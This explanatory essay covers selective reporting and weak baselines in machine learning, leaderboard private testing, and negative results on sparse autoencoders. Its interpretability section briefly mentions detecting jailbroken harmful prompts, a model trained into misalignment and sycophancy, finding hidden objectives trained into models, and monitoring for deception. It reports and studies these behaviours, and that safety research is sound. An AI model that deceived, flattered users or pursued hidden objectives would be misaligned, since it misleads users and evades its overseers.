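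None of the arguments for selection justifies the way journals and authors now favour results that differ significantly from zero. De Winter and Happee's policy requires journals to compare results with the current consensus, and Frankel and Kasy's requires them to weigh the effect on decisions. Either rule could favour a null result that contradicts a popular belief. Selecting for significance would exclude most such results, and it produced the lasting bias in de Winter and Happee's simulation.

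Frankel and Kasy also agree with their critics that it would be best to publish all results, or even all the raw data, if doing so took no resources. They suggest reading their analysis as advice about which papers should appear in the most prominent journals, where readers' attention is limited. A field could follow that advice and still deposit every result in a public archive. Most readers would see the surprising papers first, and anyone doing a meta-analysis could include the rest.

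## Selective reporting in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually propose a method, such as a new way to train an image classifier, and compare its score on a standard test with that of a baseline, an existing or simpler method. The paper succeeds if the new method scores better. Because researchers rarely test a hypothesis the way a drug trial does, they can discard failed methods, unfavourable datasets and unlucky runs without ever calculating a p-value.

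### How a useless method comes to look useful

Suppose twenty teams test the same change to a classifier, and the change has no effect on accuracy. Each team measures the gain over the baseline with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The error comes partly from the choice of test examples and partly from the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. A team writes a paper only if it measures a gain of more than 2 points. That happens by luck 16% of the time, so about three papers appear, with an average reported gain of about 3 points. The other teams move on to other ideas without publishing.

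A single team can get the same result by training ten versions of the useless method with different seeds or settings. If their errors are independent, the best version will show a gain of about 3.1 points on average, and the chance that at least one version passes the 2-point mark is 82%.

A weak baseline makes the problem worse. Suppose every team tunes its own method carefully but runs the baseline with default settings, which lowers the baseline's accuracy by 2 points. Half of the teams will now see a gain of more than 2 points, so about ten papers will appear, with an average gain of 3.6. More seeds and larger test sets would reduce the random error, but not the 2 points that come from the untuned baseline.

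### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from physics, where many researchers have trained neural networks to solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods, which work step by step on a grid. These equations describe how quantities such as velocity change across space and time, and engineers solve them to predict how air flows over a wing. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method on a fluid-related equation.

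McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning performed better, four claimed that it performed worse, and two reported similar or mixed performance. They then used two rules to check whether the 76 comparisons favoring machine learning were fair.

A fair comparison between a neural network and a standard solver holds either accuracy or running time equal. Researchers often instead time a less accurate network against the highly accurate solver that produced its training data. This can overstate the network's advantage, because the solver could also run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, at some loss of accuracy.

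The second rule is to compare against an efficient method for the equation being solved. The best standard methods can be orders of magnitude faster than poor ones, and machine learning researchers may lack the expertise to choose among them.

| Verdict on the baseline | Articles | Share of the 76 claimed wins | Share of all 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 79% | 73% |
| Possibly weak | 2 | 3% | 2% |
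| Strong | 14 | 18% | 17% |

The 79% covers only the articles that claimed a win. Nine of the ten most-cited articles in that group used weak baselines, and articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also reran comparisons from ten articles with a stronger baseline. The standard method beat the neural network in seven of them. The results for six of the ten were:

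| Learned solver | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned fluid simulator by Kochkov and colleagues | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned grid method by Bar-Sinai and colleagues | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer |
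| Solver for Poisson's equation by Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The strength of the baseline matters even when machine learning is still faster. Suppose generating the data and training the network take ten hours, and the network then solves each problem in 0.001 seconds. Compared with a baseline that takes 1 second per problem, the network saves time overall after about 36,000 problems. Compared with a baseline that takes 0.007 seconds, it needs about 6 million. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors report this break-even number.

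If seven in ten of all 60 weak comparisons would reverse, machine learning would win in 34 of the 82 articles, or 41%. The true figure could be quite different, because McGreivy and Hakim did not choose their ten reruns at random. They concentrated on highly cited articles about simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

The verdicts also depended on the judgment of two specialists in standard methods, who passed a baseline when they were unsure. They emailed the articles' authors to invite corrections and received 15 replies, of which seven agreed and six disagreed. They changed six of the 76 entries.

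#### Where the slow solvers went

Weak baselines made it possible for many articles to claim a win, but they don't explain why so few reported a loss. McGreivy and Hakim suspected that researchers were leaving out their losses. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 (95%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

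They found several kinds of selective reporting that also occur in clinical trials. Some authors gave running times for only some equations, and some highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. Three articles reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger baseline later in the text.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation directly. These networks are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this task, and the researchers who trained them must have noticed, because they had used a standard solver to check the networks' accuracy. Only seven of the 60 articles (12%) reported the difference in speed anywhere, and five (8%) reported it in the abstract. By comparison, of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 (80%)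 said so in the abstract.

The gap between 80% and 8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an article had to compare speeds to be among the 76 but not to be among the 60. Some of the 60 may also have omitted the comparison because specialists already knew the answer. The 12% figure is still good evidence that authors seldom choose to report an unfavourable comparison.

The same selection affects the 93% figure. A researcher whose solver turned out to be slow could publish its accuracy without mentioning its speed, and the paper would not be among the 82. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish unfavorable speed results that went unpublished from those left out of published papers. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence but not proof of reporting bias, and that they do not know whether the problem extends to other uses of machine learning in physics.

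### Private testing on a leaderboard

Companies that build language models can also choose among results before the public sees them. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of contests, excluding ties.

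Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels and published only the score of the model they chose to release. In contests collected from January to March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

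When a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score may be higher because voters prefer the variant, because chance favored it in the voting, or both. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

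Their simulation is a poor guide to the size of the benefit from more variants, because they put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

#### The operators' reply

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulated gains depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. If 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes against equal opponents, with no ties, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high.

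LMArena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose the higher of several noisy scores benefits from the noise. The stronger reply is that a lucky score matters less as the released model collects new votes.

The other kind of gain lasts, and LMArena considers it legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will instead find the model that best suits the site's voters. The case of Llama 4 partly supports this concern. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

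Singh and colleagues also called the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues disclosed that many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

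Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company. The rules it published in September 2025 still let developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. The site marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This helps correct for lucky scores, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried or how the others scored. Willison thought the operators' first response skipped this point, and that hiding the scores deprived people of useful information about how well companies were doing.

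### Why failed methods go unreported

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) wrote *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to make a general case for publishing failures. They began by admitting that some of their own papers had been rejected for uncompetitive results.

They define the usual null hypothesis of the field as the claim that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. A result is negative when researchers cannot reject that hypothesis. Karl and colleagues distinguish two cases:

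- A new method fails to beat the best existing ones. These results are the least likely to be published.
- An established method does worse than people expected. Recent disappointments with sparse autoencoders, networks meant to break a model's internal activations into interpretable parts, are of this kind.

Reports of failures in established methods have been valuable. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal in recurrent networks, which process sequences, fades as it passes back through many steps. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced a new type of network to overcome this problem.

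Karl and colleagues attribute the scarcity of negative results mainly to reviewers treating predictive performance as a substitute for scientific worth. An improved score is easier to judge than novelty or significance. Researchers therefore choose safe projects, and they have little reason to re-implement old methods when proposing a new one is more likely to get them published.

A model's score may also be a poor measure of its quality. Karl and colleagues cite a review that identified 2,212 studies on using machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The review examined the best 62 closely and found none of the models clinically useful. Karl and colleagues also cite an analysis of Kaggle contests, in which programmers compete to make the best predictions. In several contests, the winners' improvement was smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

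Unreported failures also lead other groups to waste effort and computing time on the same ideas. Lee (2026) adds in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models trained on the literature inherit its bias towards success, but does not test this claim.

#### Is a failure worth less than a success?

The most serious objection Karl and colleagues consider is that a method's failure may reflect bad settings or a faulty program. They answer that its success may equally reflect careful tuning or a favourable choice of datasets, so reviewers should demand good experiments in both cases.

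One setting in which a method works is enough for a convincing success, but a convincing failure has to cover the settings in which the method might have worked. As with the undersized trials that Altman and Bland discuss, a team that tries three settings and gives up has learned little about the method. The result is more informative if the team states its search budget and gives the baseline the same budget.

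#### Proposals

Karl and colleagues suggest that conferences create tracks and workshops for negative results, fund replications, and encourage researchers with successful papers to describe what did not work, perhaps in an appendix. They also want winners of machine learning contests to list their failed attempts, since they are already guaranteed a publication. They do not want negative results to make up most of the literature.

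Their most ambitious proposal resembles a registered report, except that the experiments would already be finished. Reviewers would make an initial decision from the idea and the experimental design alone. This could keep reviewers from favouring papers with good scores, but it could not stop authors from leaving bad results unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim went further and proposed that machine learning journals and conferences accept true registered reports.

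Karl and colleagues also want reviewers to favour failures that are surprising and deeply analysed, and they see little point in publishing obvious ones. That would create a new filter, so anyone estimating how often a technique works would still lack data on ordinary failures.

### How conferences treat negative results

These sources include no machine learning equivalent of the experiments in which journal reviewers judged papers that differed only in their results, so the evidence about conference reviewers is indirect.

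*LazyReview* (2025) describes a dataset built from 684 reviews of 476 papers on natural language processing, with reviewers' remarks labeled for "lazy thinking". The labeling guidelines warn against dismissing a paper because its results are not surprising or not novel, and note that many findings seem obvious in retrospect even though the field has not established them. One reviewer in the dataset called the overlap between results with and without transfer learning unsurprising. This reviewer dismissed a null result, but the guidelines' warning is not evidence of how often such remarks lead to rejection.

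*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.5%. That figure combines papers of every kind, so it doesn't show how often papers with negative results were accepted.

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors submitting to the main track to choose one of five contribution types, including one for papers whose main contribution is "understanding a negative result". Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently. Only the types for negative results and for highly novel ideas that a single paper can't fully validate carry a warning that the bar for significance and originality is high.

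NeurIPS's two example papers suggest that the standard for acceptance may be high. One proves that a risk score cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate. Both overturned or limited a widely held view. Neither reports a promising new method that failed to beat its baseline, the kind of failure that Karl and colleagues say most often goes unpublished. The announcement gives no acceptance target, and people outside the conference cannot tell whether the category helps without acceptance rates by type.

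#### Workshops and special issues

Organisers have created several smaller outlets, some of them short-lived.

| Outlet | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|
| *SIGKDD Explorations* special issue, around 2011 | Unexpected results | No follow-up |
| *Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning* | Online journal | Little recent activity by 2024 |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better! | Workshop at NeurIPS on unexpected negative results | 2023 edition on failures of foundation models, large models that others adapt for many tasks |
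| Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Unexpected or negative findings about language processing | Issued a call for papers in 2026 |
| Preregistration workshops at NeurIPS | Plans reviewed before the experiments | Held in 2020 and 2021 |

In its 2026 call for papers, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites work on failed methods, demonstrations that a common evaluation measure is unfair, and early results from unusual approaches.

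Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call the preregistration workshops and a long-running reproducibility challenge small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces that the challenge will become an official track of the 2026 conference, on an experimental basis.

None of these records shows how negative papers fare at the main conferences compared with positive papers of equal quality. A busy workshop for negative results could mean that the field welcomes them, or that researchers have nowhere else to send them.

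### Why corrections built for p-values seldom apply

Selection models, funnel plots and p-curve cannot be applied to results from a paper that gives only one accuracy figure for the new method and one for the baseline. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams write that many AI papers do not even report their sample sizes, and that many conferences and journals have no rules or guidance on them.

Selective reporting is hard to detect in machine learning even when papers report uncertainty, because the field has no shared cutoff like p = 0.05 where researchers could look for a cluster of results. The score to beat is usually the best existing one, which rises over time and differs between datasets.

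Readers could easily correct for the bias from choosing the best of several versions if authors said how many they had tried. If the versions are equally good and their scores have a standard error of 2 points, the best of five looks 2.3 points too good on average, the best of ten 3.1 points and the best of fifty 4.5 points.

Statistical tests for publication bias cannot detect weak baselines, because the bias from a weak baseline does not shrink as measurements become more precise. A neural network timed against an unnecessarily accurate solver will look about 1,000 times faster no matter how often researchers repeat the measurement. McGreivy and Hakim had to read how each comparison was made to find the problem, and had to run a better baseline themselves to measure its size.

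## Negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler baseline had outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a technique the team had invested in heavily. Many researchers had hoped SAEs would show which concepts a language model is using. McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines by rerunning other people's comparisons, whereas the DeepMind team ran the stronger baseline against a method it had itself supported.

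### What researchers wanted from SAEs

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Few of them can be interpreted individually, because the same number may be high for several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list, and using only a few concepts at a time.

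An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions by approximating each list of activations as a weighted sum:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the SAE learns, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present in the current token. A direction and its strength make up one component. Researchers train the SAE to make the approximation accurate while keeping almost all the z values at zero. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 components on Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and allowed between 80 and 320 of them to be active per token.

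Researchers work out what a component stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. Early SAEs had components that responded to DNA sequences or legal terms. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* how Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

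Many people hoped that SAEs would eventually produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts inside a model, which safety researchers could then search for signs of deception. But nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers had no correct answer to check an SAE against. They relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations and how easily its components could be described in words.

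Steven Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, criticised Anthropic's work on SAEs in a large model. He had made ten predictions about the paper in advance and judged that three came true. The paper showed that SAEs could pick out features relevant to safety, but not that they could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He complained of "cherry-picked" examples and asked for tests against baselines. Some readers replied that it was valuable just to learn that the technique worked on larger models, since few outside researchers could have tested this.

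### DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that other people cared about and that could be scored without reference to interpretability.

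The baseline was a linear probe, which compares a learned weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A sparse probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE components. Smith and colleagues did not expect the sparse probe to outperform the baseline on prompts like those it was trained on, but thought it might on unfamiliar ones. Their reasoning was that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than one with access to every activation.

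The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, wording intended to get a model past its safeguards, to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking text innocuous, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The unfamiliar test set came from other collections and included jailbreaks and innocuous uses of harmful-looking text that the probes had not seen in training. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar set.

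Smith and colleagues ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B and evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE component | Failed to fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
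| About 20 SAE components | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations | About 0.002 lower than the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The sparse probes did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. The size of the gap is less clear. In their summary, they call the 20-component probes "distinctly worse" on these prompts, but in their detailed results, five or more components largely closed the gap, and the best single component came close to the linear probe in some cases.

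The last row of the table helps explain the loss because its probes were not restricted to a few components. A linear probe on the original activations put about one pair of unfamiliar prompts in 1,000 in the wrong order. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations got about one pair in 20 wrong, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for the task.

#### Giving the SAEs a fair chance

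Smith and colleagues worried that their SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage because they had trained them on general text rather than chatbot conversations. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and, separately, fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Each approach closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Reinitialising some of the components before fine-tuning, or adding the harmful prompts to the training data, made no significant difference.

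Smith and colleagues were less sure why the SAEs had performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs might have missed some relevant directions or represented them badly, which better training could fix. Accidental patterns might also have had components of their own, so a sparse probe would not favor the real signal over them. They guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

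#### The positive finding

SAEs did help with checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that some harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and similar differences before running the final comparison.

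This complicates the result in favour of linear probes, because the probes benefited from data that the SAEs had helped to clean. But Smith and colleagues also cited work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found accidental patterns of this kind by looking at the texts that scored highest on a linear probe. Smith and colleagues thought the same approach would probably have worked for them.

### Why the team changed its priorities

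Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority and turn to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately built to deceive. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still thought them worth keeping for exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

They described the probing result as disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change. Several other groups had recently found that SAEs lost to simpler methods:

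- **Probing.** Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. SAEs won only rarely, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong.
- **Steering.** Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a given concept in its answers. Simply asking the model to do so worked better than increasing the matching SAE component, as did fine-tuning (further training on examples).
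- **Unlearning.** Farrell and colleagues tried to use SAEs to remove a model's knowledge of topics related to biosecurity, also without beating existing methods.

These results are not fully independent of the DeepMind work, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, another member of the DeepMind team, also co-authored the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' study of 500 concepts is a better check, and it also found that four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

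Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they took each component's highest value across the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such advantages disappeared when they used a more flexible kind of ordinary probe that can also draw on the whole prompt. Most other successes with a clear baseline involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of computer code.

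Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as their supporters had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". That argument requires knowing how often people had tried and failed. The DeepMind team knew about its own attempts and had read about several others because other researchers had published them. A researcher who had seen only the successful demonstrations could not have drawn the same conclusion.

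The team posted the work as informal notes on a research forum instead of submitting it as a paper, explaining that the results did not seem a good fit for a paper but might be useful to others. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the notes, continued to work on SAEs after the team changed its priorities. Later in 2025, he led the release of Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's newer Gemma 3 models.

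### Comparing SAEs with random ones

DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful, while other researchers asked whether the usual ways of scoring SAEs could show that they had learned anything about the model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They also trained SAEs on copies of those models with random parameters, which had no learned concepts to find. They then ran a standard automated interpretability test, in which one language model describes an SAE component from the texts that activate it, and a model uses that description to predict where else the component will be active.

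SAEs trained on the random copies of the largest models scored about as well as those trained on the real models. A high score therefore did not show that an SAE had found something the model had learned. The scores may be similar partly because language is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network can preserve that sparsity. In smaller models, the test did distinguish the real models from the random copies.

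Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the standard scores did not capture. Components from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whatever the layer. Those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

#### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data because the true features of real activations are unknown. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, setting the number of directions and how many were active to the correct values. They counted a direction as recovered if some SAE component closely matched it.

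When all 3,200 directions were equally common, one type of SAE, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (one found three), although they reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others, as happens with concepts in real text. All four types of autoencoder now reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. This could be a serious weakness for safety research, because the concepts that matter most may be rare.

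The number of directions an SAE can choose from helps explain the failure. With 3,200 directions in a space of 100 numbers, some combination of 20 will approximate almost any activation fairly well, even if none of the directions is correct. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the correct directions. The artificial directions occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expected realistic data to be harder.

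#### Partly random SAEs on real models

They also trained SAEs on real language models while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one version, they fixed every component's direction at a random value. In another, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. If the standard scores measured learning, these restricted SAEs should have scored much worse than normal ones.

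Korznikov and colleagues reported that their baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The causal editing score measures whether researchers can change one fact in a model, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

However, the closest matches generally came from the version whose directions could move, and these SAEs had considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A direction that meets this requirement can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target unrelated to its starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

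SAEs with completely fixed directions reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But on probing with a single component, they matched the trained SAEs in at least one setting, with both scoring 0.70. That result reflects the same selection advantage as in the private leaderboard tests, because the probing test picks the best match from tens of thousands of components, and some will match a given concept by chance.

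The random baselines therefore undermine some of the standard scores more than others. Korznikov and colleagues presented their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the technique.

### Did the tests ask the right question?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange with the DeepMind team that its experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than really testing SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, he wrote, a sparse probe might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In his view, that would be a limitation of interpretability in general, on a task where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

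Nanda replied that safety researchers care about concepts like harmful intent. He thought that if a linear probe can find such a concept and an SAE can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted slightly worse performance from SAEs, but he took a large gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts.

The two disagreed more about what to conclude from the evidence than about the evidence itself. Marks thought when an ordinary method beats an SAE, researchers should usually become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary method if researchers use it only to classify text, without examining the direction it learned. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind authors, said he had already become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had moved towards other work.

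A reader of the DeepMind notes raised a different objection, that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the test data. An SAE that accurately captured the model's concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the human one. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

#### Known and unknown concepts

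Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly when researchers started with a concept and wanted to detect it, steer towards it or remove it, and well when researchers wanted to find concepts they had not thought of. Many methods can work with a known concept, and SAEs are at a disadvantage there because their reconstruction loses information.

Suppose a news site wants to know what makes people click on headlines. Without an SAE, an analyst has to suggest possible reasons, such as negativity, and test each one. With an SAE trained on the headlines, the analyst can look for components that predict clicks and see what they represent. The question-mark component that helped the DeepMind team is also a discovery of this kind.

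The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, so the same results cannot be used to test it. Movva, a co-author of their paper, also led one of the two main successes they discuss, a study on generating hypotheses from text. A better test would compare SAEs with strong alternatives on new discovery tasks.

Marks gave two examples in which such alternatives had made an earlier SAE success less impressive. In one exercise, researchers had to find a hidden objective that others had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to using an SAE. In the other, Marks and colleagues had used SAE components to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.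 Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems. He still thought interpretability could help when nobody has data that separates the unwanted cue from the intended one.

#### OpenAI's use of SAEs

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate misbehaviour in a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one good and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

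They wanted to know which SAE components had made the misaligned answers more likely. Their SAEs typically have about 2 million components, so removing each one in turn would have taken too long. Instead, they used the slope of the model's error to estimate the effect of removing each component, and kept the 100 whose estimated effects differed most between the bad and good answers. To check these estimates, they increased or suppressed each of these components while the model was writing and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

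The highest-ranked component was associated with outrage and extreme language. It also ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have. Increasing this component in well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other component tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had not expected the two behaviours to share a cause.

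This supports the idea that SAEs can reveal unexpected concepts, but it doesn't show that the researchers needed an SAE. Their method did better than random components and another way of choosing SAE components, but they did not report a comparison with a method that uses no SAE. One such method would be to use the difference between the model's average activations on good and bad answers, which a commenter on the DeepMind notes recommended for both detecting and steering behaviour.

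### Opinion in late 2026

SAEs remain in common use, although researchers now make more modest claims for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability by 27 researchers, calls SAEs a standard tool with systematic failure modes. When two SAEs of the same type are trained on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of their components match. The survey advises treating an SAE's components as one workable description of the activations, not as the true list of the model's concepts.

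Their practical advice is close to the conclusions of Peng and colleagues and the DeepMind team. They suggest that researchers who already know which concept they want to find consider a method trained to find it, such as a probe. They also recommend comparing SAEs with several baselines in work where safety matters. Barez and colleagues still list SAEs, alongside probes, among the promising methods for monitoring a model for signs of malice or dishonesty, although probes did better in the DeepMind test of a similar task.

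They also warn that investing too much in mechanistic interpretability could take resources from safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. Some of the newer evidence they cite supports Marks's view that the problem extends beyond SAEs. In one 2026 study, AI agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading its activations than by reading transcripts of its output.

### Why these failures became public

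DeepMind's team said it changed course because of its own negative results on SAEs together with those of other groups, so keeping the other results private might have delayed the decision. The correction still took time, as the DeepMind notes appeared about a year and a half after Anthropic published its first major SAE work in October 2023. Much of the early enthusiasm rested on examples and scores that did not include strong baselines.

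Failures of SAEs were also unusually likely to be reported. SAEs were famous, so evidence against them was news. This fits the model by Nissen and colleagues, in which null results become easier to publish once a claim is widely believed. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The DeepMind researchers worked for a large company and had already published many successful papers, so reporting a failure was probably not much of a risk for them. A student whose new method fails to beat a linear probe has neither a famous method to write about nor an established career.

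Even useful comparisons can be hard to find. A commenter on the DeepMind notes described 2023 experiments that compared several simple ways of finding directions in a model's activations. The experiments showed that linear probes were very good at classification, two years before this surprised the DeepMind team. The results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper on another subject, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they should have been a separate paper.

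None of this shows how many other attempts to use SAEs failed and went unreported, and interpretability has no equivalent of the TESS archive that would record them. The SAE literature would look much the same whether researchers had tried SAEs on many other tasks and quietly dropped them or had reported most of their serious attempts.

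## Robustness claims that failed on re-evaluation

Refuting a published defence is a positive result in robustness research, whereas interpretability researchers usually gain little by showing that someone else's method doesn't work. Researchers have refuted dozens of published defences, so errors in the robustness literature tend to come to light. Failed attempts to break a defence may be less likely to be published than successful ones.

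### What a robustness claim is

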